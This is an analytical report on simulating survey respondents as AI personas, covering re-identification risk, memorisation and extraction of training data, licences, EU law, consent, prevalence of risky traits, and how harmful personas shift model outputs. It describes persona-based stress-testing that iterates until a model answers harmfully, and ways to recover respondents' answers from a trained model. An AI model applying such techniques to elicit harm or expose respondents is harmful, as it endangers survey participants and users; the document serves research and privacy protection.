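A person who is unique in a survey may not be unique in the population. The main GSS sample for 2024 has 3,309 people. If adults were spread evenly over the 1.05 million combinations of characteristics, only about five pairs of respondents would share one, so nearly every respondent would be unique in the file. But about 256 adults outside the file would share each respondent's combination, so anyone who matched a record to a neighbour with the same characteristics would have a 1 in 257 chance of being right. A combination that no respondent has may still exist in the population, because the survey reached only about one adult in 82,000 and misses most of the combinations that exist.

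This protection disappears if the person searching the file knows that the neighbour took part. A husband who was at home during his wife's interview only has to find the one record that fits her. He can also use what he knows of her opinions to narrow the search.

The public GSS file gives a respondent's region instead of state. With four regions, the six facts above form only 84,000 combinations, with an average of about 3,200 adults in each. But NORC's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list detailed occupation codes among the variables in the 2024 data. With 500 occupations, the average falls to about six adults per combination, and adding religion or number of children would lower it further.

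### Where a respondent's data can leak

When researchers use a hosted model, every persona they put in a prompt goes to the company that runs the model. For *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, researchers sent the profiles of Dutch panel members to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The records had numbers instead of names, but they still contained combinations of facts that might identify someone. How much this exposes people depends on whether the company stores its users' prompts, lets staff read them or trains new models on them. The UK Data Service also points out in its *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) that researchers have to delete their data at the end of a project, which they cannot do on someone else's servers.

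A persona set that anyone can download is even harder to withdraw. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) released about a million personas for testing AI systems and other digital products. Of these, 599,847 come from material about real people, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and the GSS. The team removed names and contact details, and it did not design the data for reconstructing identifiable people. But the calculation above uses neither names nor contact details. A profile can have up to 1,290 attributes, although the team leaves blank those that the source does not support. Someone who guesses that a profile came from Wikipedia could look for the matching article. The facts in the article are already public, but any personality traits that a model read into them are not.

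*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, a paper from Amazon, publishes its code but withholds individual histories and the personas linked to them because of the risk of re-identification. This makes its results harder to check.

Training a model further on respondents' records stores information about them in its parameters. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text, some containing names and telephone numbers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A model trained on survey records could leak respondents' answers in a similar way. Someone who knows half of a respondent's answers could enter them and see how the model completes the record. Respondents with unusual combinations of answers face the greatest risk because, without many similar people to learn from, a model can predict those combinations only by memorising them.

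A model can also infer information that a respondent never disclosed. In the Amazon study, the model's guesses included each person's religion, income and race. On GSS data, 81 percent of its most confident guesses were right, against 39 percent of less confident ones. Refusing to state an income therefore offers limited protection if the record also contains a job, an education and a few hundred opinions. Survey files can also contain other people's judgements of respondents, such as the interviewers' observations in the 2024 GSS data of respondents' looks and grooming and how clean their homes were.

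Wrong guesses can do as much harm as right ones if someone connects them to a person. Suppose that 2 percent of respondents have a drug addiction, and a model classifies 90 percent of people correctly, both with and without an addiction. Out of 10,000 respondents, it would correctly label 180 as addicted and wrongly label 980. About 84 percent of the people with that label would have no addiction, but an employer who recognised one of them could not tell that the label was wrong. Similarly, a colleague who recognised the home care aide in her invented backstory might well believe that she keeps a revolver in her bedside drawer.

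### Remedies and their costs

The oldest way to reduce the risk of identifying respondents is to make categories coarser. In NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the GSS team explains that advances in statistical disclosure analysis have increased this risk. For the 2024 data, the team merged categories for region, household composition, religious denomination, HIV testing and number of sexual partners, and moved other details, including a question on injecting drugs, to restricted files that researchers must request. The finer categories remain public for earlier years, so people who answered in 2018 have less protection than those who answered in 2024.

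Coarser categories protect ordinary respondents well. Grouping ages into five-year bands reduces the 84,000 combinations in the example to 16,800 and raises the average number of adults in each from 3,200 to about 16,000. But coarser categories hinder research about unusual people. A safety tester who wants to simulate someone who injects drugs, or someone from a very small religious group, now has less detail to use in the public file. The GSS team can reverse such decisions. It first grouped all Asian Americans into one category, then separated them again after a further review found that respondents would still have enough protection.

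Researchers can instead build each persona from several people. They might summarise ten similar respondents, so that no persona matches any one of them. But if one of the ten has threatened his partner, the summary will probably leave that out. Researchers can also resample, for example by taking one trait from one respondent and the next from another of the same age and sex. This keeps each trait as common as it was but can break the links between traits. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 respondents have severe depression, 60 have recently lost their homes, and 30 are in both groups. Drawing the two traits independently for 3,000 personas gives only about one with both (3,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 1.2). Drawing both from the same respondent preserves the link, but the persona then contains more of one person's record.

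Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Including someone's record can make any result at most 11 percent more likely if ε is 0.1, but up to 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1.

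To protect a count, statisticians usually add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 people at an ε of 0.5. This noise barely affects a count of 1,500, but it turns a count of 3 negative 11 percent of the time. Each additional table weakens the privacy guarantee, so a persona with hundreds of attributes requires either a lot of noise or weak protection. Developers can also train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much it learns from each record, but the model then learns least about people who resemble nobody else in the data.

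Researchers can keep the records intact and avoid sending them to an outside company by running the model on their own computers. This requires suitable hardware and usually means using a less capable model. It does not prevent the other leaks, because a published persona set is just as revealing when it was made locally.

Archives can also keep the full records but restrict who sees them. The UK Data Service lets anyone download open data, gives registered users "safeguarded" data with a remote risk of identification, and keeps personal or especially sensitive data in a secure environment. Researchers need accreditation and training to enter that environment and cannot copy anything out of it. Two staff members check every result before release.

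Language models are often unavailable in secure research environments. ICPSR (2024), a data archive at the University of Michigan, had none in its secure enclaves when it set out its policy on language models. UK LLC, a British service for long-running health and social studies, does not let researchers bring a pre-trained model into its secure environment or take any AI model out. Using coarser categories, group summaries or noise to protect privacy loses the rare respondents that safety tests need. Secure environments keep these respondents in the data, but researchers cannot use them in simulations there. An archive could solve this by installing an approved model inside its own enclave and checking the personas and answers before releasing them.

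### What surveys tell respondents

In *For Survey Participants*, NORC promises GSS respondents that nobody will ever identify them or associate their names with their answers. It also promises that "all published results will be in summary form" and that it does not sell or share their information. The document does not mention AI or explain that anyone can download individual respondents' answers with the names removed.

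NORC presumably means that nobody can connect the answers to a person. If so, the public file keeps the promise as long as nobody can re-identify the respondents. Even so, a respondent who reads about summaries and percentages would hardly expect strangers to have a row of data with several hundred of her answers. NORC also tells the people it selects that "your opinions cannot be replaced by anyone else". It says this to explain why they should take part, but some of them might object to a simulation because of it.

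The European Social Survey is more open about the risk. Its *ESS R12 Data protection information sheet for respondents* (2025), which it gives to people in Ireland, warns of a slight possibility that their combined answers may identify them. The organisation keeps the answers indefinitely and says it will probably be unable to delete them once it has removed names and addresses. Its general web page, *Survey Participants*, lists citizenship, age, country of birth, occupation, ancestry and region as facts that together might identify someone. The page describes the risk as limited to unpublished answers, whereas the Irish sheet also acknowledges a risk for published ones. Neither text mentions AI simulation.

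The script that opens the standard World Values Survey questionnaire has interviewers promise strict confidentiality and explain that the answers will help people understand what the world's population believes and wants from life. That purpose covers many kinds of research, but few respondents would take it to include a model answering new questions in their place.

Pew also promises confidentiality to members of its American Trends Panel and publishes anonymised records from most of its surveys. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, Pew could ask them whether researchers may build personas from their answers, and leave out those who refuse. The European Social Survey cannot ask its past respondents, because it has deleted their contact details to protect them.

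Park and colleagues collected their two-hour interviews to build simulations, so they could ask for consent to that use before the interviews began. The first version of their paper describes two levels of access. Researchers can openly use the twins' combined answers to a fixed set of tasks, but they need to pass a review to get individual twins' answers to new questions. The transcripts stay private. These controls suit the material because a two-hour life story contains far more identifying facts than a survey file.

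Specific consent has limits too. A participant may agree to be simulated for research without foreseeing that someone will ask her AI twin whether she would leave her husband. Reviewing new tasks protects her better than any wording on a consent form she signed years earlier.

### What data licences allow

Researchers must also follow the terms under which they obtain the data, and these terms vary by source even for the same GSS records. The file is available from NORC's own site, Berkeley, the Roper Center and ICPSR. NORC's *Terms and Conditions* require users to use the data responsibly but contain no specific rule about AI or re-identification. ICPSR prohibits attempts to identify respondents and, according to its *Are there restrictions on what people can do with my data?*, requires anyone who identifies one by accident to report it. ICPSR also restricts the use of language models, so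 a researcher who obtained GSS records there may not enter them into an ordinary chatbot.

Archives differ on whether users may give their data to AI tools. ICPSR forbids giving data to a model that retains them, because it considers this passing the data on to the company. GESIS, the main German archive for social science data, calls uploads to services such as ChatGPT a transfer to third parties that poses high risks for research subjects. It plans to finish introducing its new terms by the end of 2026. The UK Data Service also prohibits uploads to online tools without written permission, but says it often gives permission when the risk is low.

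| Archive | Online model that keeps the data | Online model that keeps nothing | Local or isolated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Forbidden | Public files, with permission | Public and restricted files, with permission |
| UK Data Service | Written permission needed | Written permission needed | Allowed within the licence |
| GESIS | Forbidden | Forbidden | Restricted |

Privacy depends on where the data go and who keeps them, and an archive can learn little about either from a model's name. ICPSR gives Llama as an example of a model that retains data, but anyone can run Llama on a computer with no internet connection, in which case its developer, Meta, receives none of the data.

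Some studies have added their own rules, including health studies that would be especially useful for research on risky traits. ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data* describes the rules for three of them. MIDUS, a study of middle age in the United States, revised its conditions in March 2026 and bars users from uploading even its public files to platforms such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. NSHAP, which studies the health and relationships of older adults, has a similar ban and considers requests to use more secure models case by case.

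Archives of interviews face the same problem with more revealing material. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)* that giving its data to a tool that may train on them would violate its agreements with depositors. It allows the use of unrestricted data with services that commit by contract not to keep the data. ADP, the Slovenian social science archive, permits AI only on the researcher's own computer or on secure infrastructure.

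Publishing personas can break rules that archives wrote before personas existed. Users of the UK Data Service's safeguarded data must delete derived datasets when a project ends and register again before using the data for a different purpose. They may not publish table cells based on one or two people, and the service recommends a minimum of ten when they publish several results from the same data. A persona that closely follows one person's record is a result based on one person, so publishing it would probably break these rules.

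The European Social Survey is more permissive. Its Creative Commons licence lets people adapt and share the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and use the same licence for the result. The survey discourages people from hosting copies elsewhere, and its statutes leave commercial use of its intellectual property to case-by-case decisions. The World Values Survey also offers its data for non-profit use, but prohibits users from redistributing the files.

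Licences, unlike the technical remedies, restrict only the researcher who accepted them. The UK Data Service can cut off that researcher's access or take legal action. But someone who downloads a persona set from a public website has made no promise to the archive, and may not know which survey the personas came from.

### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A record without names still counts as personal if anybody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, such as combining it with other data. In September 2025, in a dispute over a bank's creditors and shareholders, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same coded records may be personal data for an organisation that has the key to them but anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of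 identifying anyone. A persona could therefore be personal data for a survey institute that still has its respondents' addresses but anonymous for the company running the model.

The regulation gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sex life. The Court ruled in 2022 that this can include information that lets others deduce these details. A model's guess about an identifiable respondent's sexual orientation could therefore fall under the stricter rules, even if the respondent never answered a question about it.

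Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The regulation does not treat further use for scientific research as incompatible, provided that the researchers apply safeguards such as collecting no more than they need and replacing names with codes. An academic who uses survey records to simulate voting has a good case under this rule. A company that uses them to sell access to digital twins has a weaker one, although privately funded research can also qualify as scientific.

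The European Social Survey's legal grounds for processing answers are its task in the public interest and scientific research, rather than consent. People can refuse to take part, but the survey does not need their agreement again for each later study. They also have a right to object, though in practice only while the survey can identify them.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. It said regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, is not anonymous. A model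 trained on a person's survey answers to predict their other answers seems very similar. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, that can also affect whether others may lawfully use it.

The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025. They would write into law that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify anyone from it, and would define scientific research to explicitly allow a commercial aim. Both changes would make it easier to build personas from survey records. In February 2026, the board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data because it would weaken people's protection.

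### Does simulating a respondent need new consent?

The argument against asking respondents for consent again is that simulating them can resemble ordinary statistical practice. Statisticians have long imputed missing answers without asking respondents to approve each method. A researcher who simulates 3,000 people on a secure computer and publishes only the total is doing much the same with a different tool. The total also serves the purpose respondents agreed to, which was to help others understand public opinion. Asking again would be impossible for most past surveys, and it would bias new ones if people with certain opinions refused more often.

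A digital twin answers as a particular person. The GSS lets respondents skip any question, but a twin can answer even the questions its respondent chose to skip, such as those about income or sex life. Statistical imputation also fills in missing answers, but only for a fixed list of survey questions. A twin can discuss anything with anyone for as long as the file exists, including in tests where it plays an abuser or someone considering suicide.

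Each argument is right about some uses. Broad consent to research covers combined estimates that never leave a research setting. Anyone who wants to make a lasting simulation of one recognisable person should ask that person first, because broad consent does not extend that far, especially if outsiders can question the simulation. Personas based on single anonymous records fall between these cases, and whether broad consent covers them depends largely on whether someone could realistically identify the respondent and on what the persona is for.

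A promise to let respondents withdraw their data can be hard to keep. If a researcher puts each record in a prompt only when needed, deleting the record stops further simulations of that person. If the researcher has trained a model on the records, reliably removing one person's influence may require retraining it without her record. Nobody can recall a persona set that thousands of people have downloaded. If the records are anonymous, a respondent who asks for removal also cannot show which one is hers. To be honest with respondents, researchers should tell them before the interview when withdrawal will stop being possible, as the European Social Survey does for deletion.

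Commercial use raises a question of fairness as well as privacy. NORC tells GSS respondents, "This is not a marketing survey." Yet the MatrAIx personas draw partly on GSS records, and one of the project's example uses is asking how many consumers would still buy a six-pack of soda after a two-dollar price increase. NORC is not selling anything, and its terms do not forbid such uses. But a respondent who spent 90 minutes on what she understood to be public research could reasonably feel misled if a soft drinks company consulted her persona. The non-commercial licences in Europe fit that expectation better, but they also exclude companies with harmless projects.

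Simulations can also wrong people without identifying anyone. Pew's synthetic surveys made especially large errors for Black adults and Republicans. If a city uses such a survey to decide which services Black residents want, the results may misrepresent all of them, including the great majority who were never in the sample. Data protection law does little to help them because the simulation contains no information about any identifiable individual. Individual consent does not solve this either, because people who agree to the use of their own records cannot agree on behalf of everyone who shares their race or religion.

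Indigenous peoples have developed one response to this gap, the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, a people should benefit collectively from data about it and have authority over how the data are used. The principles are easier to apply to a nation with a recognised government than to Republicans or the unemployed, who have no body that could consent for all of them. For such groups, researchers can at least compare the simulated answers with real ones from the group before publishing, report the error for that group, and ask some members whether the personas resemble anyone they know.

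## How risky traits are spread across people and personas

The respondents who need the most privacy protection, such as people who inject drugs, are often the ones safety testers most want to simulate. To simulate them well, a tester needs to know how common they are, who they are, and whether the records that seem to describe them are true.

A risky trait can be a disposition to harm others, an attitude that favours harm, or a vulnerability that mainly endangers the person who has it. It is better to count the three separately, because a single total of "risky people" would group a suicidal teenager with a skilled manipulator.

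The best-known dispositions to harm others are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, together called the dark triad. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes narcissism as grandiosity with a sensitive ego, Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation and flexible morals, and psychopathy as a lack of normal emotional responses to other people. All three involve pursuing one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or causing harm to others. Psychologists often measure them with the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements for each trait.

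Attitudes that favour harm include support for political violence. Someone can hold such an attitude without having an aggressive personality, and may never act on it. Vulnerabilities include suicidal thoughts and delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence).

### Psychopathy

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults have psychopathy. The estimate falls to 1.2 percent with the strictest measure, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires an interview and a review of the person's records. Few of the studies used this checklist or its short version, and one of those that did examined 203 American managers and executives. The rate was higher among men than women, and higher in samples from companies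 than among students or the general public.

Most evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, like height, so the number of psychopaths depends on the cutoff researchers choose. The Hare checklist gives a score from 0 to 40. Researchers usually count people who score 30 or more as psychopaths, but some use a cutoff of 25 to identify a milder form.

Other scales set the average at 50 and the standard deviation at 10. A Belgian study in the review counted people who scored above 70, while an Australian one used a cut-off of 65. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 percent of the people used to set the scale will score above 70 and 6.7 percent above 65, whatever the scale measures. The choice of cut-off alone can therefore nearly triple the reported prevalence. Published figures reach 21 percent in some groups, according to *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish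 adults*.

### Support for political violence

A research group at the University of California, Davis, has surveyed a large panel of randomly recruited US adults every year since 2022. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, report these weighted results from 8,248 people:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims | 35.6% |
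| Violence is at least sometimes justified "in general" for an important political aim | 24.3% |
| Violence is usually or always justified "in general" for such an aim | 2.5% |
| Very or completely willing to kill someone for such an aim | 1.8% |

Supporters of political violence make up more than a third of the population or about one person in forty, depending on which survey answer a researcher counts as support.

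The highest figure is partly due to the long list of aims. Suppose nobody supported violence, but 2 percent of people ticked "usually justified" by accident on each of 20 questions. If these errors were independent, 33 percent of people (1 − 0.98²⁰) would appear to support violence for at least one aim. Real errors tend to come from the same people, so the effect would be smaller, but a long list still gives everyone more chances to be counted as a supporter.

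Some aims can also be read differently. For example, 11.9 percent of respondents said force or violence was usually or always justified "to reinforce the police", and some of them may have been thinking of lawful arrests. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Most who had said yes to political violence had misunderstood the question. Some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure, and others had thought of historical struggles abroad.

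Inattentive respondents can also raise the figures. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the median estimate of support was 2.9 percent in a set of experiments that described specific violent acts, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier surveys. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that the earlier scales often counted four of the five possible answers as support. If 20 percent of respondents choose at random on such a scale, they alone add 16 points.

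Low estimates of support for political violence also depend on the survey question. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the political figure they hate most. A survey about a stranger or a general principle could miss this support.

### Suicidal thoughts and psychosis

SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance abuse, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025. It estimates that 5.3 percent of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.8 percent had made a plan and 0.9 percent had attempted it. The rates were higher among adolescents aged 12 to 17, at 10.3, 5.1 and 2.9 percent. A persona described only as "suicidal" could represent any of these groups, although someone who has thoughts of suicide but no plan needs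 a different response from someone who has a plan.

Psychotic disorders, which can involve delusions and hallucinations, are much rarer. In *Psychotic Disorder*, Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues use a survey from 2023 and 2024 to estimate that 0.4 percent of adults in England had had one in the previous year. The estimate is based on only 16 confirmed cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

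The team combined this survey with two earlier ones to see where cases cluster. About 1.0 percent of people in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods had a psychotic disorder, but almost nobody in the least deprived fifth did. The rate was 2.1 percent among people with a common mental health condition such as depression or anxiety, compared with 0.1 percent among everyone else. A tester who added delusions to randomly chosen personas would therefore give them to too many personas who live in prosperous neighbourhoods and have no common mental health condition.

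The English survey also shows how hard it is to find these people with simple questions. Ten percent of participants met at least one screening criterion, such as taking antipsychotic medication or having heard voices. Clinically trained interviewers then examined 276 of them and confirmed a psychotic disorder in only 16, or about 6 percent. Asking people for their own diagnosis would miss most cases, because only 37 percent of those with a disorder thought they had ever had psychosis or schizophrenia.

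### What large surveys miss

General surveys like the GSS and the World Values Survey rarely include a clinical examination or a dark-triad scale. Researchers more often give dark-triad scales to small groups of volunteers. Lulla and colleagues, for example, recruited 318 people through a website that pays participants. They can use this sample to study how the traits relate to each other, but not how common they are.

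The figures for psychopathy, political violence and suicidal thoughts also come from surveys of different people. A researcher who wants a persona with a level for all three usually has to combine records from several surveys or use a model to estimate the missing values. Neither method shows how often the traits occur together in one person.

People also under-report traits they are ashamed of or that could get them into trouble. When SAMHSA asked adolescents whether they had deliberately harmed themselves without wanting to die, 11.2 percent said yes, 2.9 percent were unsure and 5.6 percent did not want to say. Even if every yes and no was true, the real figure could be anywhere from 11.2 to 19.7 percent.

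The surveys on political violence, suicide and psychosis all leave out people in institutions. The UK government notes that earlier rounds of the English survey also missed people in hostels and other temporary housing. These gaps can matter more for personas than for the overall rate. Suppose that 0.7 percent of adults are in prison, roughly the US figure, and that a disposition occurs in 20 percent of prisoners and 1 percent of other adults. Including prisoners would raise the overall rate only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, but a survey without them would miss one in eight of the people with the disposition, probably including many of the most violent.

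### Why most reports of a rare trait can be false

Surveys can also count people who do not have the trait. Suppose that 1 percent of people have it and 90 percent of them report it, while 2 percent of everyone else ticks the same box by mistake or as a joke. In a survey of 10,000 people, the result would be:

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
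| Report the trait | 90 | 198 | 288 |

In the survey, 2.9 percent of people report having the trait, almost three times the true rate. Of these 288 reports, 198 (69 percent) are false. Most are false because people without the trait outnumber those with it 99 to 1. Although 98 percent of people without it answer correctly, the 2 percent who don't outnumber the true reports. If 20 percent of people had the trait, the same error rates would make only 8 percent of the reports false.

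If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false-report rate) / (true-report rate − false-report rate).

Here that gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1 percent. But a small error in the assumed false-report rate changes the estimate greatly. Assuming 2.5 percent instead of 2 lowers it to 0.4 percent.

This correction helps a pollster who only needs the total, but not someone building personas, because it does not identify which 90 of the 288 records are true. If a researcher turns all 288 into personas, most of them will simulate people who misread a question.

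If the errors were accidental, researchers could remove most false reports by asking about the trait twice in different words. Of the 100 people with the trait, 81 would report it both times. Of the 9,900 others, only about 4 would make the same mistake twice, so about 5 percent of the people who reported the trait both times would not have it. But this does not work if the same people give false answers to every question.

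### Bogus respondents

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 US volunteers that Pew Research Center ran just after the 2024 election. The survey included four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 percent said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one trap question.

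An error rate of this size makes data on rare traits almost useless. Suppose 1 percent of people have a trait, and 10 percent of both those with it and those without it answer wrongly. The measured prevalence will be 10.8 percent, and 92 percent of the people who report the trait won't have it.

Many bogus respondents simply say yes, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for further paid questions. In Pew's survey, 7 percent of adults said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so records with many risky traits are especially suspect. If three unrelated traits each occur in 1 percent of people, only one person in a million has all three. A survey of 10,000 volunteers would probably contain no such person, but it might contain hundreds who say yes to everything. A tester who searched the survey data for the most dangerous combination of traits would mostly find bogus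 respondents.

Bogus respondents can also make a group look more dangerous than it is. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because survey companies are looking for more respondents from those groups. The share of people who failed the trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among those who said they were Hispanic than among those who said they were white. Personas built from such data could wrongly link violence or drug use to young Hispanic people because of the bogus respondents' answers.

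Trap questions about impossible experiences worked fairly well as a remedy. After Mercer removed everyone who failed one, the share saying yes to at least 10 of the 15 other questions fell from 7 to 1 percent. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, because many honest people refused to give their names while some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter.

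Surveys that recruit people at random, such as the GSS and Pew's own panel, largely avoid the problem because nobody can sign up for the money. They still contain a few careless or joking answers, which matter when a trait is rare. Suppose 1 percent of people have a trait and all of them report it. If 1 percent of everyone else also reports it, about half of all reports are false. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA*, from an earlier round of the UC Davis survey, warns that inattentive or strategic answers could bias its estimates of uncommon views.

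### What simulation changes

A persona built from an accurate survey record may still not behave like the person it describes. Besides leaving out people with unusual opinions, a model may rely on stereotypes about who has a given trait.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, tested this with psychoticism, a personality trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Despite its name, it is not a psychotic illness. The team gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a matching person for each one, specifying the person's gender, sexual orientation, race, religion and politics. They then changed the psychoticism answers on every questionnaire to give the highest possible score, left the other answers unchanged, and had the models invent new people.

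| | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, highest psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 89% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 97% | 3% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the large shift. Llama 3.1 70B instead raised the share of men among its personas from 78 to 94 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B described a heterosexual man every time. No model produced a conservative with high psychoticism, although 43 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's original personas were conservative. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being LGBTQ+.

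The questionnaire may explain part of the result. Its six psychoticism questions cover topics such as debt, drugs, marriage and following society's rules, and none is about hurting anyone. A model could interpret the highest score as describing an unconventional person and then choose an identity it associates with such people. This would still be a stereotype, but a different one from the belief that non-binary people are dangerous. These personas might also be less dangerous than the trait's name suggests.

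GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires while playing students, so the study can't show how common the trait is among LGBTQ+ people. The models are also old by now, and current ones may behave differently. But a tester who used Claude's 826 personas to see how a chatbot treats antisocial users would really be testing how it treats non-binary users. Taking the demographics from the respondent's own record avoids this problem.

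A model may portray a persona inaccurately even when the persona's demographics are right. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied personas with an opinion that is unusual for their group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. They had seven models write statements each persona would agree with, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each statement supported the persona's opinion. On average, the models succeeded 9.7 percentage points less often with these personas than with personas whose opinion was typical of their group. On political questions, the success rate fell from 92.5 to 75.9 percent. Some statements expressed the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt gave the opposite one.

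Such combinations are common in real life. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of ten beliefs strongly associated with the other side. The models they tested are now several generations old, and the study covered opinions on politics, race and gender rather than risky traits. Still, a similar failure would matter in a safety test. A model told to play a cheerful, successful woman who is planning her suicide might leave out the plan or make her obviously despairing. The test would then not show how the chatbot responds to people whose danger is easiest to overlook.

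Stereotypes about violence could be wrong in the same way. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* (2026) reports that 52.2 percent of Republicans who support Donald Trump's MAGA movement think violence is usually or always justified for at least one political aim, compared with 32.1 percent of strong Democrats. But 1.5 percent of the MAGA Republicans and 1.4 percent of the strong Democrats said they were very or completely willing to kill for such an aim, a difference well within the margin of error. A model given only the information about which party approves of violence more often would probably assign most of the people willing to kill to that party.

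### What a count of risky personas means

Suppose a company builds 10,000 personas from a survey and finds 288 that report a willingness to kill for a political aim. If the survey used a random sample and the company applied the weights, it can say that about 2.9 percent of the covered population would answer that question the same way. It also has up to 288 profiles to use in tests. To say how many people are willing to kill, it would need to know how many of the answers are false and how many willing people did not say so.

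Comparisons over time need less information than estimates of the true level. If the wording, sample and error rates stay the same, a rise in the count probably reflects a real change even when the level is wrong. In the UC Davis survey, the share of people who thought violence was justified for at least one aim rose from 32.3 percent in 2024 to 35.6 percent in 2025, which suggests a modest increase in approval.

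The count measures how many people have risky attitudes or traits, not how many are dangerous. Most people who approve of violence for some aim say they are unwilling to commit it, and many of those who say they are willing will never do it. Someone with high psychopathy may never commit a crime, and someone with suicidal thoughts may be a danger to nobody else. Predicting harm would require recording people's behavior over time, which a survey of attitudes and traits does not do.

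Nor does the count show how often an AI system will behave dangerously. For a system that talks to the public, that rate is

Σ (share of conversations with each type of person × chance of a harmful response to that type).

A population survey counts adults rather than conversations with a chatbot. Suppose people with a certain vulnerability make up 1 percent of adults but have 5 percent of the conversations, because they use the chatbot every night. If it responds harmfully in 2 percent of their conversations and 0.1 percent of everyone else's, the overall rate is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.2 percent, and about half of the harmful responses go to 1 percent of adults. The survey could supply only the 1 percent figure. The company running the chatbot would need its own usage records for the 5 percent and tests for the rates of harmful responses.

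## What a risky persona does to a model's behaviour

If a model's assigned role includes a risky trait, such as a wish to dominate other people, the model may only describe itself that way, or it may also give different advice, accept more harm in a dilemma or misuse a tool. Researchers have good evidence that such personas change what models write and which options they choose in written tests, but much less evidence about what models do when their choices have real consequences.

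### Personas built around values

In *When Personas Become Harmful*, researchers at the University of Michigan and LG AI Research built personas around ten values that psychologists use to compare people, including power, tradition and universalism. Models with these personas commented on controversial statements from debate websites and the news. None of the requests was malicious. Another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), depending on whether it violated nine principles of global citizenship from UNESCO, such as respect for human rights and diversity.

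| Model | No persona | Persona | Persona, after extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

A model wrote the personas in this test, and they do not represent people in any population. A program kept revising the personas and statements until GPT-4o-mini gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit. It got a harmful answer for 47 percent of the debate topics and 55 percent of the news topics. Repeated attempts can produce such rates even if most personas are harmless. If each version had a 12 percent chance of eliciting a harmful answer, at least one of five versions would do so 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.88⁵).

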